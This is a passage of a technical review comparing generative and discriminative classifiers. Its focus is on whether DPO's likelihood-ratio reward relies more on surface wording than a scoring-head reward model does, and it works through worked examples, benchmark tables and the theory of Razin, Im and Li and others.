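This fits the reversal Li and colleagues found. With s = 0.15, discriminant analysis had almost no gap between majority and minority examples, while logistic regression had a large one. With s = 0.6, discriminant analysis did consistently worse than logistic regression, both on familiar data and on minority examples.

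Logistic regression did badly at 0.15, though it would be nearly perfect with unlimited data, because of the noise features. With a thousand of them and only a few dozen training examples, each example has a nearly unique pattern of noise. Logistic regression can fit an example by putting small weights on its pattern, without learning that the core feature is always right and the cue isn't. Its weights on those two features then end up roughly proportional to their average agreement with the label, which is 1 for the core feature and 0.8 for the cue. In the experiments, logistic regression needed thousands of examples to stop relying heavily on the cue, while discriminant analysis put almost no weight on it after 16. With so few examples, discriminant analysis can't invert its covariance matrix exactly, so the hand calculation shows only the weights it should approach as the data grow.

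Li and colleagues varied the strength of the cue and the noise and mapped which training method did better. Generative training tended to do better when there was a lot of noise, and discriminative training when there was little. In between, discriminative training did better on familiar data and generative training on minority examples. They placed CelebA and CivilComments in this middle region based on which classifier had done better, so the map can't yet predict which will do better on a new dataset.

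The example also shows that discriminant analysis gives the most weight to whichever feature is most consistent within each class, whether or not it is the feature people care about. In Razin and colleagues' agree-or-disagree pairs, the opening phrase matches the label every time, so it has no variance within a class and the formula would put essentially all the weight on it.

### Small training sets and noisy text

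Generative text classifiers have long done well with little data, as classical theory suggests. *Latent-Variable Generative Models for Data-Efficient Text Classification* (Ding and Gimpel, 2019) used recurrent networks, an older kind of language model, and found that the discriminative version tended to do better once there were about 5,000 to 10,000 examples per class. *Discriminatively-Tuned Generative Classifiers for Robust Natural Language Inference* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2020) trained a model to predict one sentence given another sentence and the logical relation between them, then tuned it with a discriminative loss. On one standard dataset, the model got 50.6% right with 100 examples per class, compared with 47.4% for BERT, a pretrained encoder. With all the data, BERT got 90.6% right and the generative model got 82.2%.

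Kasa, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Generative or Discriminative?*, ran a much larger comparison with transformers, the architecture behind current language models. They trained five designs from scratch:

- an encoder with a linear head that predicts the label, which is the discriminative design
- a left-to-right model with the label first, like the one that Li and colleagues used
- a left-to-right model with the label last
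- a masked model, which fills in hidden words and, at test time, a hidden label
- a diffusion model, which reconstructs text after most of it has been masked

The experiments used nine datasets, seven training sizes from 128 examples to the full data, and models with 1, 6 and 12 layers. There were 2,835 runs in total, with three random seeds for each combination. The performance measure was weighted F1, which combines false alarms and misses for each class, then averages across classes in proportion to how common they are.

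Whether the two regimes appeared depended on model size. With 12 layers, the label-first and diffusion models beat the encoder on small training sets, and their advantage shrank as the data grew, but on the full data the masked model did best, not the encoder. With 6 layers, the diffusion model led at first and the encoder later overtook it, much as the classical theory predicts. With a single layer, every design performed close to chance on small training sets, and only the encoder improved much with more data. A generative classifier may need enough capacity to model the text before it benefits from doing so.

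They then damaged the test texts by deleting tokens or replacing them with random ones. The table gives the share of tokens they had to damage before the weighted F1 of models trained on the full data fell by 10%. A higher share means the model is more robust to this damage.

| Design | Deleted, 6 layers | Deleted, 12 layers | Replaced, 6 layers | Replaced, 12 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder | 47.8% | 51.1% | 37.8% | 32.2% |
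| Label first | 46.7% | 37.8% | 30.0% | 28.9% |
| Label last | 51.1% | 46.7% | 21.1% | 22.2% |
| Masked | 46.7% | 34.4% | 32.2% | 31.1% |
| Diffusion | 53.3% | 54.4% | 34.4% | 35.6% |

The label-first model was less robust than the encoder in all four tests. But random damage differs from a misleading cue because it doesn't favor the wrong label. A classifier that relies a little on every word could be less robust to random damage and still avoid shortcuts.

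### The same benchmark with the opposite result

Several of the same researchers later tested shortcuts directly in *Generative vs Discriminative?* (Kasa, Raavi and colleagues, 2026). They also trained left-to-right models on CivilComments with the label before or after the text, but got nearly the opposite result from Li and colleagues. The table shows results for the largest models they trained from scratch.

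| Position of the label | Li and colleagues: overall / worst group | Kasa and colleagues (2026): overall / worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Before the text (generative) | 79.8% / 61.4% | 90.0% / 36.7% |
| After the text | 91.7% / 35.4% | 92.1% / 54.0% |

The results may conflict partly because the classifiers differ in how readily they call a comment toxic. The smallest generative model in the 2026 experiments had an accuracy of 88.6%, a weighted F1 of 0.833 and a worst-group accuracy of zero. A classifier would get exactly these figures by calling every comment non-toxic, so they don't show whether the model relied on identity words. The generative classifier in Li and colleagues' study had an overall accuracy below 88.6%, so it must have flagged many non-toxic comments as toxic. Flagging more comments raises accuracy on the toxic groups even if the classifier is no better at recognizing toxicity.

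The two teams also chose which version of each model to keep by different rules. Li and colleagues used an accuracy that counts both classes equally, while the 2026 study used weighted F1, which favors the more common class. Class balance matters on this benchmark. *WILDS* (2020), which introduced this version of CivilComments, reached 69.2% on the worst group with a pretrained encoder just by reweighting the two labels in training. One would need to compare the classifiers at the same flagging rate to separate reliance on shortcuts from a tendency to flag comments.

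Kasa and colleagues also tested a shortcut based on style, which is closer to the concern about preference judges. They had a language model rewrite movie reviews in Gen Z slang or mock-Shakespearean English, and paired slang with positive reviews in up to 90% of the training data. At test time, style was random. At 90%, the generative model's accuracy on its worst combination of style and sentiment was close to zero, while BERT's was about 27%. The two models had different architectures and pretraining, and each result comes from a single random seed, but the gap grew steadily as the shortcut strengthened.

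They argued that discriminant analysis has an unfair advantage over logistic regression because an exact formula gives its weights, while logistic regression has to search for them. So they returned to artificial data like Li and colleagues' and trained two small neural networks of nearly equal size by the same procedure. The discriminative network did better, and the generative one got worse as they added noise features. But the generative network modeled each feature with a single normal distribution, given the label and the earlier features. The cue's distribution has two peaks in each class, one for the examples where the cue is right and one for those where it misleads, so the network couldn't represent it correctly. A language model gives every possible next token its own probability, so it doesn't have this limitation.

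The case for generative classifiers is therefore strongest for diffusion models on images. It may not carry over to autoregressive models, which predict each part of an input from the parts before it. In *Your VAR Model Is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier*, Chen, Inouye and Gao (2026) built a classifier from an autoregressive image model, which predicts a coarse version of the whole image and then progressively finer ones. They didn't see the same robustness to changed test data that others had reported for diffusion. Preference judges are usually autoregressive too, although they predict one token at a time from left to right.

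Li and colleagues' results are hard to reconcile with the complaint that DPO's likelihood-ratio reward relies more on surface features. They found that a classifier that compares probabilities for the whole text relied less on misleading cues than one that predicts the label directly, even when both had the same left-to-right architecture. A likelihood-ratio judge also compares probabilities for the whole text, but Razin and colleagues found that it relied more on particular words than a judge with a scoring head did.

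## Whether a DPO reward is a generative classifier

The two results may have different causes. Li and colleagues trained their generative classifier to predict the text instead of the label, and they also computed its score from the probability of the text. Razin and colleagues trained both of their judges to predict the label and changed only how the score was computed.

For a preference judge, the label is which of two responses a person chose. Given a prompt x and responses y₁ and y₂, the Bradley–Terry loss fits

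P(y₁ chosen | x, y₁, y₂)

The loss takes the prompt and both responses as given, so it doesn't train the judge to predict them. By Ng and Jordan's definition, the DPO reward and the scoring head are therefore both discriminative classifiers. Pretraining doesn't distinguish them either, because both start from a language model that learned by predicting text.

The DPO loss can fall while the model gets worse at predicting good responses. Suppose the reference model gives both responses a probability of 0.001, and training lowers the chosen one to 0.0005 and the rejected one to 0.0001. With β = 0.1, the gap between the scores grows from 0 to 0.16 and the DPO loss falls from 0.69 to 0.62. But the usual language model loss, the negative log of the probability the model gives the text, rises from 6.91 to 7.60 on the chosen response.

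| Classifier | What it learns to predict | What its score is |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring-head judge | The choice, given both responses | A weighted sum of the hidden representation |
| Likelihood-ratio judge (DPO) | The choice, given both responses | A log-ratio of text probabilities |
| Naive Bayes, as usually fitted | The words, given the class | A log-ratio of text probabilities |
| Li and colleagues' text classifier | The words, given the class | A log-ratio of text probabilities |

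### A generative formula with discriminative training

Naive Bayes can have this combination too. Azeraf, Monfrini and Pieczynski (2020), in *Using the Naive Bayes as a Discriminative Classifier*, rewrote its formula in terms of p(c|xᵢ), the probability of the label given a single feature. With n features, it becomes

p(c|x) ∝ p(c)¹⁻ⁿ · p(c|x₁) · p(c|x₂) · … · p(c|xₙ)

This version doesn't require the probability of the inputs, so a developer can fit it by gradient descent to predict the labels. If each p(c|xᵢ) is a logistic function of its feature, the result is exactly logistic regression. Azeraf and colleagues conclude that "generative" and "discriminative" can describe how people use a model rather than what kind of model it is.

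Ordinary naive Bayes overcounted the phrase "In my view" because it used the true frequencies, 60% and 40%, for each of the three tokens. Discriminative training keeps the same formula, which treats the tokens as independent, but uses whatever frequencies best predict the labels. These could be 53.4% and 46.6% for each token, a ratio of 1.145, which gives the true odds of 1.5 when cubed. This corrects the overcounting, but the frequencies no longer describe how often the words appear.

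In *GeDi*, Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020) trained GPT-2 Medium, a 345-million-parameter language model, to write text in a given class, such as positive or negative movie reviews. The model classified a text by comparing the text's probability under each class, adjusted for length. The training loss was a weighted average of a generative loss on the words and a discriminative loss on the class. Adding the discriminative loss made the model a more accurate classifier than purely generative training did, but worse at predicting text. So the training objective matters even when the score has the same form. However, they did not use preference pairs, and higher accuracy doesn't show which cues the model relied on.

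### When the formula changes nothing

The form of the score can also make no difference at all. Suppose a model gives each whole response a probability of

π(y) = π_ref(y) · exp( θ · ψ(y) ) / Z

where ψ(y) is a list of features of the response, θ holds their weights, and Z makes the probabilities total one. The prompt is fixed, so it is left out here. The likelihood-ratio score is then

β ln [ π(y) / π_ref(y) ] = β θ · ψ(y) − β ln Z

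As in the derivation of DPO, the Z term cancels when the loss compares two responses, leaving βθ · (ψ(y⁺) − ψ(y⁻)). A scoring head with the same features and the weights βθ would give the same difference in score, so the two losses are equal for every θ. If the two judges were trained on the same pairs from the same starting point, they would rank every pair of responses the same way and rely on surface features to the same degree. Shi and colleagues note that in this case the two methods also need the same amount of data.

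A scoring-head judge can also define a probability distribution. Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, assume that people pick y₁ over y₂ with probability p*(y₁) / ( p*(y₁) + p*(y₂) ), where p* is a "preference distribution" over responses. This is the Bradley–Terry model with the score ln p*. They proved that if a judge reaches the lowest possible loss, exponentiating its scores and scaling them to sum to one gives p*. In a simulation, a small network learned a two-peaked distribution from 32,768 comparisons between pairs of numbers. Every Bradley–Terry judge has an associated distribution in this sense, so having one is not enough to make a judge generative.

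### Why language models are different

A language model generates a response one token at a time, and at each step it rescales the probabilities of the possible next tokens to total one. The log-probability of a response therefore includes a separate normalizer for every prefix (the prompt plus the tokens so far), rather than one for the whole response. Two responses share these normalizers only up to the first token where they differ. After that, their prefixes are different, so the normalizers don't cancel.

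Suppose every response consists of an opening, "Indeed" or "Honestly", followed by "yes" or "no". The reference model uses each opening half the time. It gives "yes" a probability of 90% after "Indeed" and 10% after "Honestly". People prefer "yes" and don't care about the opening, so the only feature is whether the answer is "yes", and its weight is 1. Let β = 1.

| Response | Score with one normalizer for the whole response | Score with a normalizer for each prefix |
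|---|---|---|
| Indeed yes | 0.38 | 0.07 |
| Honestly yes | 0.38 | 0.84 |
| Indeed no | −0.62 | −0.93 |
| Honestly no | −0.62 | −0.16 |

With one normalizer, every "yes" scores exactly 1 point more than every "no", but with a normalizer for each prefix, that holds only between answers with the same opening. "Indeed yes" scores just 0.22 points more than "Honestly no" and well below "Honestly yes". "Yes" already had a 90% probability after "Indeed", so that probability could not rise much.

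Training can correct this by also changing the probability of the openings, which a scoring head doesn't need to do. To give both "yes" responses the same score, training has to raise the probability of "Indeed" from 50% to 68%, although the opening has no effect on quality. If the adjustment is wrong, the judge will favor one opening over the other.

The two judges also differ in their features. For one-token responses, the only prefix is the prompt, so the normalizers do cancel. Razin and colleagues show that in this case, if the hidden representations are frozen, both judges are logistic regressions. The scoring head uses the representation of the prompt and response together and has one list of weights. The likelihood-ratio judge uses the representation of the prompt alone and has a separate list of weights for every token in the vocabulary. The classical theory compares generative with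 discriminative training, but both judges here are trained discriminatively.

### What a generative preference judge would look like

To build a generative preference judge, a developer could train one copy of a language model to predict chosen responses and another to predict rejected ones. The score would be

r(x, y) = ln p⁺(y|x) − ln p⁻(y|x)

where p⁺ and p⁻ are the probabilities from the two models. This looks like the DPO score with β = 1, but the training is ordinary next-token prediction. It raises the probability of a rejected response under the second model, whereas DPO lowers the rejected response's probability relative to the chosen one's. A single model could do the same job with a class token for "chosen" and another for "rejected", as in Li and colleagues' classifier.

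The score would measure something slightly different from a Bradley–Terry reward. Suppose people choose a concise response over a rambling one 80% of the time and pick at random between two of the same kind. The Bradley–Terry scores should then differ by ln 4 = 1.39. If 10% of candidate responses are concise and each pair is drawn at random, 15.4% of chosen responses and 4.6% of rejected ones are concise. The generative scores are then ln(15.4/4.6) = 1.21 for concise and ln(84.6/95.4) = −0.12 for rambling, a gap of 1.33.

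If both responses in a pair are independent draws from the same distribution, the generative score is ln [ w / (1 − w) ], where w is the chance that the response is preferred to another random draw. In the example, w is 77% for concise responses and 47% for rambling ones. If choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, a response with a higher reward also has a higher w, so the reward and the generative score rank responses the same way.

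That can fail if the pairs aren't random. Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C and C to D, but the dataset only compares A with B and C with D. B always loses and C always wins, so a generative judge would rank C above B. These pairs give the Bradley–Terry loss no information about the order of B and C, so that order would depend on the judge's features. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026) gives a general condition under which the ratio reflects the true ranking. For any two ranks, the higher one's share of chosen responses divided by its share of rejected responses must be at least as large as the lower one's.

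### Experiments with ratios of two models

In *Dr. SoW*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2024) came closest to testing such a judge. They scored responses by the log-ratio of the likelihoods assigned by two existing models, one better aligned with human preferences than the other. Across 221 model pairs on RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs with human-verified labels, they found that the ratio usually worked better when the difference in alignment was larger.

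The table gives the accuracy of three Mistral-7B judges. The base model was trained on general text, the fine-tuned model was then trained to predict example answers, and the DPO model was also trained on preferences.

| Judge | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model over base model | 79.6% | 65.6% | 52.8% | 70.0% | 67.0% |
| DPO model over fine-tuned model | 92.2% | 60.5% | 82.4% | 73.8% | 77.2% |
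| Scoring-head judge | 96.6% | 60.5% | 87.0% | 77.4% | 80.4% |

Only the first judge compares two models that both learned by predicting text. Its accuracy was close to chance on safety, but it did best on hard chat questions. Xu and colleagues used the first two judges to label training data for a chatbot. Training on the first judge's labels raised the chatbot's length-adjusted win rate on a standard test from 22.9% to 23.3%, while training on the second's raised it to 39.9%.

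This is weak evidence against generative judges, because neither model in the first ratio was trained on pairs of chosen and rejected responses. That ratio measures whether a response looks more like an example answer than like general text. Example answers may rarely include the refusals that a safety test requires, and a judge trained on preference pairs might do much better. The evidence is also weak because the judges were trained on different data.

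Other projects use parts of this design. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) describes training a language model on text with a "good" label attached, so that it learns the probability of text given that it is good. The model was meant to generate good text rather than judge it. *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation* (2024) compares a response's probability under a prompt asking for good behavior with its probability under a prompt asking for bad behavior. This gives a generative score without preference data, but the two classes come from instructions rather than people's choices.

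*Everyone Deserves A Reward* (2023) reports an earlier finding that scoring-head judges transferred better to new tasks when they also learned to predict the preferred responses. This training is partly generative, but it doesn't model the rejected responses, and the judge doesn't use the response probabilities in its score.

Some methods sound generative but are discriminative. *Direct Density Ratio Optimization* (Higuchi and Suzuki, 2025) treats preferred and unpreferred responses as samples from two distributions and estimates the ratio between them directly, without fitting a separate model to each. It doesn't use the Bradley–Terry model or need paired responses. Higuchi and Suzuki proved that, under their assumptions, the trained model converges to the distribution of preferred responses as the data grow. But the main part of the loss they used in practice is logistic regression that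 separates preferred from unpreferred responses.

No published experiment seems to have trained a generative judge, a DPO judge and a scoring-head judge on the same preference pairs, starting from the same language model. Such an experiment could test all three on paraphrased responses. The generative and DPO judges would differ mainly in how they are trained, and the DPO and scoring-head judges mainly in how they compute a score.

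### What the classical theory would predict

Both judges can be misspecified, although the classical results on misspecification don't carry over directly. Both make the Bradley–Terry assumption, and Higuchi and Suzuki proved that it rules out some preferences. For example, no set of scores can reproduce a cycle in which people usually prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

One judge can also fail when the other doesn't. Shi and colleagues assumed unlimited data and compared DPO with the two-stage method, which trains a reward model and then a policy. If the reward model can represent the true reward but the policy model can't represent the best policy, the two-stage method does at least as well as DPO. In the reverse case, DPO does at least as well as the two-stage method. When neither model can represent its target, either method can do better, even if one model can represent strictly more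 than the other. The outcome then depends on how good a reward each method learns. Shi and colleagues measured the quality of the final policy, not ranking accuracy.

The table shows what the classical theory would predict if DPO were the generative half of a generative-discriminative pair, and what remains of those predictions given the shared training objective. Here n is the number of features and m is the number of training examples.

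| Property | If DPO were the generative classifier | Given that both judges learn to predict the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Convergence rate | DPO could need on the order of log n preference pairs where the scoring head needs n. | The log n result doesn't apply, because DPO doesn't estimate each word's frequency separately. The speed of each judge depends on its features and, for DPO, on the adjustments for each prefix. |
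| Asymptotic bias | With unlimited data, DPO would have at least as high an error rate as the scoring head. | Neither judge has a guaranteed advantage. They reach the same loss if both can represent the true reward up to a constant for each prompt. |
| Sensitivity to misspecification | A wrong model of how people write responses would distort DPO's scores, and its loss would approach its limit at a rate of 1/√m. | Both judges minimize the log loss on the choice, so both can approach their limits at a rate of 1/m. Those limits are worse if a judge can't represent the true reward or if choices don't follow the Bradley–Terry model. |

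## How one training step changes the reward of other wordings

Both reward models learn to predict the same choices, so if one depends more on particular words, the reason must be how training on one response changes the scores of others. Razin and colleagues derived how a single training step on one preference pair changes the score of another response ȳ to a prompt x̄.

For a small learning rate η, the score of ȳ changes by η times the inner product of the direction in which the update moves the judge's parameters and the direction that would raise that score fastest. The score rises if the two directions point roughly the same way.

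In a full transformer, these directions have billions of entries and no simple form. Razin and colleagues therefore assume that the hidden representations stay fixed during training. Training then changes only the head u in the scoring-head judge and only the unembedding matrix U in the likelihood-ratio judge. U turns a hidden representation into next-token probabilities and has one row per vocabulary token. They justify the assumption partly by noting that reward models with fixed representations have performed competitively.

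### The scoring head

For the scoring-head judge, the change is

Δr(x̄, ȳ) = η g · h(x̄, ȳ) · ( h(x, y⁺) − h(x, y⁻) )

Here g is the probability the judge currently gives to the wrong choice, so the step shrinks as the judge learns the pair. The rest of the expression is an inner product, so the score of ȳ rises if its representation is more closely aligned with that of the chosen response than with that of the rejected one.

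In the earlier three-number example, the chosen response had the representation (0.9, −0.4, 1.1) and the rejected one had (−0.6, 0.3, 1.0). The difference is (1.5, −0.7, 0.1), and g is 0.128. Suppose the paraphrase "My response would be certainly" has the representation (0.8, −0.3, 1.0), close to the chosen response's. Its inner product with the difference is 1.51, so a step with η = 0.1 raises its score by about 0.019. If "I lean toward nope" has the representation (−0.5, 0.2, 1.1), its inner product is −0.78, and the same step lowers its score by about 0.010.

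Because only the representation matters, a French translation with the same one would gain exactly as much.

### The likelihood ratio

For the likelihood-ratio judge, every token of ȳ interacts with every token of the two training responses:

Δr(x̄, ȳ) ≈ η g β² [ Σ ρ(y⁺) · hₖ · hₗ⁺ − Σ ρ(y⁻) · hₖ · hₗ⁻ ]

Here hₖ is the hidden representation just before token k of ȳ, and hₗ⁺ and hₗ⁻ are the representations just before token l of the chosen and rejected responses. Each sum runs over all pairs of positions, so two 100-token responses give 10,000 terms. If the coefficient ρ were always 1, the formula would look much like the one for the scoring head, with representations summed over positions.

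But ρ depends on the tokens. For a token a in the new response and a token b in the training response, it is

ρ = [ 1 if a = b, otherwise 0 ] − p(a in b's context) − p(b in a's context) + Σ p(v in a's context) · p(v in b's context)

where the sum covers every token v in the vocabulary. The probabilities come from the model at that point in training.

Suppose the chosen response has "agree" at some position, and the new response has a similar context. In both contexts, the model gives a probability of 0.4 to "agree", 0.4 to "concur" and 0.2 to "disagree". The last term is then 0.16 + 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.36. If the new response also uses "agree", the coefficient is

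1 − 0.4 − 0.4 + 0.36 = +0.56

If it uses "concur", the coefficient is

0 − 0.4 − 0.4 + 0.36 = −0.44

If the two hidden representations are aligned, this pair of positions raises the score of a response that repeats "agree" and lowers the score of one that uses a synonym. This happens because next-token probabilities must sum to one, so making "agree" more likely takes probability from the alternatives. The gradient lowers the logits (the numbers that the model converts into probabilities) most for the alternatives that were most probable, and a good synonym is usually among them.

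For most pairs of tokens, the effect is much weaker. If neither token is likely in the other's context, the two negative terms are close to zero and ρ is zero or slightly positive. ρ is therefore most clearly negative where two words could easily replace each other, as in a paraphrase. A match always makes ρ positive, but it can be tiny. If the model already gives the token a probability of 0.99 in both contexts, ρ is at most 0.0002.

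### When a paraphrase loses reward

The rejected response also affects the result. Suppose it has "disagree" in the same context where the chosen response has "agree". The table gives the sum of the two responses' coefficients for that position, with the sign reversed for the rejected one.

| Token in the new response | From the chosen "agree" | From the rejected "disagree" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
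| agree | +0.56 | +0.24 | +0.80 |
| concur | −0.44 | +0.24 | −0.20 |
| disagree | −0.24 | −0.96 | −1.20 |

"Concur" loses reward, although it means the same as the chosen word. It still ends up with a higher reward than "disagree", so a judge that compared the two would rank them correctly.

*Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025) tracked the probabilities of several responses during DPO training, including variants of the chosen and rejected ones. All the probabilities fell, but those of the rejected response and its variants fell the most. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) attributes such declines to a "squeezing effect", in which lowering the probability of an already unlikely response shifts probability toward outputs that were already likely.

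The ranking reverses only if the paraphrase of the chosen response loses more reward than the paraphrase of the rejected one. In the agree-or-disagree experiment, where likelihood-ratio judges ranked almost every paraphrased pair incorrectly, the opening words are a likely cause. Both paraphrases of the chosen responses open with "My", as do half of the rejected responses in training. Both paraphrases of the rejected responses open with "I", but no training response does.

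At the first position, the context is just the prompt. If "In" and "My" start out equally probable, training on "In my view, the answer is yes" over "My judgement: no" gives "My" a total coefficient of −1 at that position and "I" a coefficient of zero. The first word therefore counts against the correct answer. This suggests that the judges failed partly because the paraphrases reused a word from the rejected response, though it may not be the whole explanation, since later tokens also contribute.

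### Training on "Yes" and testing "Sure"

In the table above, any other token in the vocabulary would also get a total of −0.20, regardless of its meaning. This leads to the starkest result, for single-token responses.

Suppose we train the judge on "Yes" over "No" and test whether it assigns "Sure" a higher probability than "Nope". Each update adds a multiple of the prompt's hidden representation to the row of U for "Yes" and subtracts the same multiple from the row for "No". The rows for "Sure" and "Nope" never change. Their probabilities still change, because all probabilities must sum to one, but both change by the same factor.

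In the next table, training has raised the logit for "Yes" by 2 and lowered the logit for "No" by 2. Other tokens share the remaining probability.

| Response | Probability before | Probability after | Score with β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 30% | 83.4% | 1.02 |
| No | 30% | 1.5% | −2.98 |
| Sure | 10% | 3.8% | −0.98 |
| Nope | 10% | 3.8% | −0.98 |

"Sure" and "Nope" stay tied however long training continues. The judge also scores "Nope" 2 points above "No", although they mean the same thing.

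A scoring head can do better. Suppose its representations have two entries, one for agreement and one for formality: (1, 0.2) for "Yes", (−1, 0.1) for "No", (0.8, −0.5) for "Sure" and (−0.9, −0.6) for "Nope". If u starts at zero, training moves it in the direction (2, 0.1). With u = (2, 0.1), "Sure" scores 1.55 and "Nope" scores −1.86, so the head ranks them correctly without having been trained on either.

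Razin and colleagues generalize this in their Theorem 2. It assumes that:

- Hidden representations stay fixed.
- Every response in the training set is a single token.
- Each judge has some setting of its trainable parameters that ranks every training pair correctly.
- Training uses gradient descent with a small enough learning rate. For β up to 1, this means below 2/B², where B is the length of the longest hidden representation in the training set.

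Under these assumptions, both judges eventually fit the training set perfectly. By the theorem, however, the likelihood-ratio judge has an accuracy of exactly 0.5 at every step on test pairs made of single tokens that were never responses in training, whatever the hidden representations and the starting matrix are.

The scoring head eventually ranks correctly at least the test pairs that a particular vector u* ranks correctly. This is the shortest vector that satisfies

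u · ( h(x, y⁺) − h(x, y⁻) ) ≥ 1

for every training pair. It is known as the max-margin separator, because it separates chosen from rejected responses with the widest possible gap. The proof relies on a 2018 result by Daniel Soudry and colleagues, who showed that gradient descent on logistic regression converges to this direction when the data are separable.

### Representations that don't separate meaning from style

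The theorem guarantees that the likelihood-ratio judge fails, but the scoring head can still do worse than chance if u* ranks the test pairs badly.

Suppose the representations, written as (agreement, formality), encode formality twice as strongly as agreement, and the training pair is "Yes" at (1, 2) over "Nope" at (−1, −2). Training moves u in the direction (2, 4). With u = (2, 4), "Yep" at (1, −2) scores −6 and "No" at (−1, 2) scores 6. Training has mostly taught the head to score formal words higher, while a likelihood-ratio judge would leave "Yep" and "No" tied.

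Razin and colleagues tested whether real representations have the structure the head needs. They computed u* for the agree-or-disagree responses using the language models before reward training, then applied it to the paraphrases. It ranked 100% of the pairs correctly with instruction-tuned models and about 97% with base models. This is an easy case because the responses differ mainly in whether they agree with a statement. Two chat answers can differ in length, tone, accuracy and much else, and the direction that separates chosen from rejected answers in training may combine several of these differences.

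### New prompts with the same responses

Im and Li (2024), in *On the Generalization of Preference Learning with DPO*, used nearly the same assumptions but got a much more encouraging result for DPO. They varied the prompts and kept the responses the same. In their example, the prompts are statements that a risk-averse person would or wouldn't make, and the model should answer "Yes" to one kind and "No" to the other, including for statements it hasn't seen.

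Their formula shows why the two results are compatible. With single-token responses and fixed representations, a training step on prompt x changes the score gap for a test pair on prompt x̄ by

η g β² · (token factor) · h(x̄) · h(x)

The token factor depends only on which words the two pairs share. After a step on "Yes" over "No", it takes these values:

| Test pair | Token factor |
|---|---|
| "Yes" should beat "No" | 2 |
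| "Yes" should beat "Nope" | 1 |
| "Sure" should beat "No" | 1 |
| "Sure" should beat "Nope" | 0 |
| "No" should beat "Yes" | −2 |

When the words are the same, the result depends on how similar the prompts' representations are, measured by h(x̄) · h(x). DPO can therefore use the meaning of a prompt much as a scoring head uses the meaning of a response. When all the words are new, the factor that multiplies this similarity is zero, so the similarity has no effect. A single familiar word is enough to move the gap in the right direction.

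Im and Li modeled prompts as clusters of points. Each concept, such as risk aversion, has two clusters, and each cluster has a fixed preferred response and a fixed rejected response. They proved that if the clusters are tight enough and don't share too many response tokens, DPO ranks all the training pairs correctly after a limited number of steps. They also bounded the error on new prompts by 2KQ² exp(−Q^¼/6), where K is the number of concepts and Q is the number of examples in each cluster.

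This simplified bound is uninformative at realistic dataset sizes, because even with one concept it stays above 100% until each cluster has about 5.6 billion examples. Im and Li also derived a tighter version, and their experiments are more informative. They trained every parameter of a Llama 2 model on 1 to 16 behaviors from the same Persona dataset that supplied the agree-or-disagree prompts. The score gap grew on both new and training statements, and it grew faster when the model had fewer behaviors to learn.

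In a longer response, the score a likelihood-ratio judge gives each word can also depend on the words before it. The theorem about single-token responses does not cover this.

### When the representations can change

In practice, developers usually train the whole model. Razin and colleagues acknowledge that this adds terms to both formulas, and that these terms depend on the architecture and are hard to interpret. They trained all the parameters in their experiments and argue from the results that the extra terms don't cancel the effect.

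The claim that "Sure" and "Nope" stay tied doesn't survive this change, however. Razin had already studied the question with other colleagues in *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024). They treated each hidden representation as something that training can move directly. A step on "Yes" over "No" then moves the prompt's representation in the direction U(Yes) − U(No), the difference between the two rows of the unembedding matrix. The log-probability of any other token z changes in proportion to

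U(z) · ( U(Yes) − U(No) )

plus an amount that is the same for all such tokens. Suppose the rows are (1, 1) for "Yes", (−1, 1) for "No", (0.8, 0.6) for "Sure" and (−0.8, 0.4) for "Nope". The difference is (2, 0), so the formula gives 1.6 for "Sure" and −1.6 for "Nope". The likelihood-ratio judge now learns to prefer "Sure", because the rows also carry information about meaning.

This kind of transfer can go wrong. With the same rows, training on "Sure" over "Yes" gives a difference of (−0.2, −0.4). If the row for "Certainly" is (0.9, 0.8), the formula gives −0.5 for "Certainly", −0.2 for "No" and 0 for "Nope". "No" and "Nope" both gain reward relative to "Certainly", even though the training pair contained only words for agreement. This happens because subtracting one similar row from another removes most of the meaning they share and leaves what distinguishes them.

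*Unintentional Unalignment* found both patterns in real models. It used DPO to train a model on one Persona prompt at a time, with single-token responses. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" over "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as low as 0.03 on average, while variants such as "yes" gained probability. When it was trained to prefer "Sure" over "Yes", the tokens that gained probability included "No" and "Never".

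The likelihood-ratio judge can generalize to unseen words, but partly through vectors that describe individual tokens, while the scoring head uses a vector for the whole response. The head's advantage is therefore still plausible when the representations can change, but it is no longer proven.

### Longer responses and longer training

In ordinary preference data, few tokens are completely new. Razin and colleagues' chat training set had 2,000 pairs, with responses of up to 512 tokens, enough to include most common English words. Theorem 2 therefore has little direct bearing on an English paraphrase of a chat answer. The formula with ρ is more relevant because it covers responses of any length and any mixture of familiar and unfamiliar tokens.

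*Unintentional Unalignment* measured coefficients of the same kind in two preference datasets, UltraFeedback and AlpacaFarm, and found that most were positive. This fits the calculation above, in which only interchangeable words give a strongly negative ρ. So for most pairs of positions, alignment with the chosen response raises the score, as it does with a scoring head. But those measurements compared chosen responses with rejected ones. A paraphrase substitutes one word for another in many more places than a rejected response does, so its coefficients could differ.

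The same paper offers evidence that literal overlap isn't all that matters in DPO. It compared ways to predict when training lowers the probability of the chosen response, based on how similar the two responses in a pair are. The best predictor used their hidden representations, summed over all positions. In UltraFeedback subsets of 512 pairs, a higher value on this measure always went with a larger fall in probability. Edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other, didn't predict the falls. The experiment tracked the training responses and not new wordings, but it shows that a likelihood-ratio judge's learning can depend heavily on hidden representations.

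The formulas are also limited to a single training step. The probabilities in ρ change as the model learns, so a synonym that loses reward early in training may later lose less, or gain. *Se-DPO* reports that the tokens with the largest rewards early in DPO training have limited overlap with those that have the largest rewards at the end. Theorem 2 covers the whole training run, but only for single-token responses.

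### More general theory

Sasaki and Sato (2026), in *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, drop both the fixed representations and the single-token responses. They assume instead that training changes the model so little that its log-probabilities are approximately linear in all its parameters. DPO then becomes logistic regression on the features

Φ = β ( ∇ ln π(y⁺|x) − ∇ ln π(y⁻|x) )

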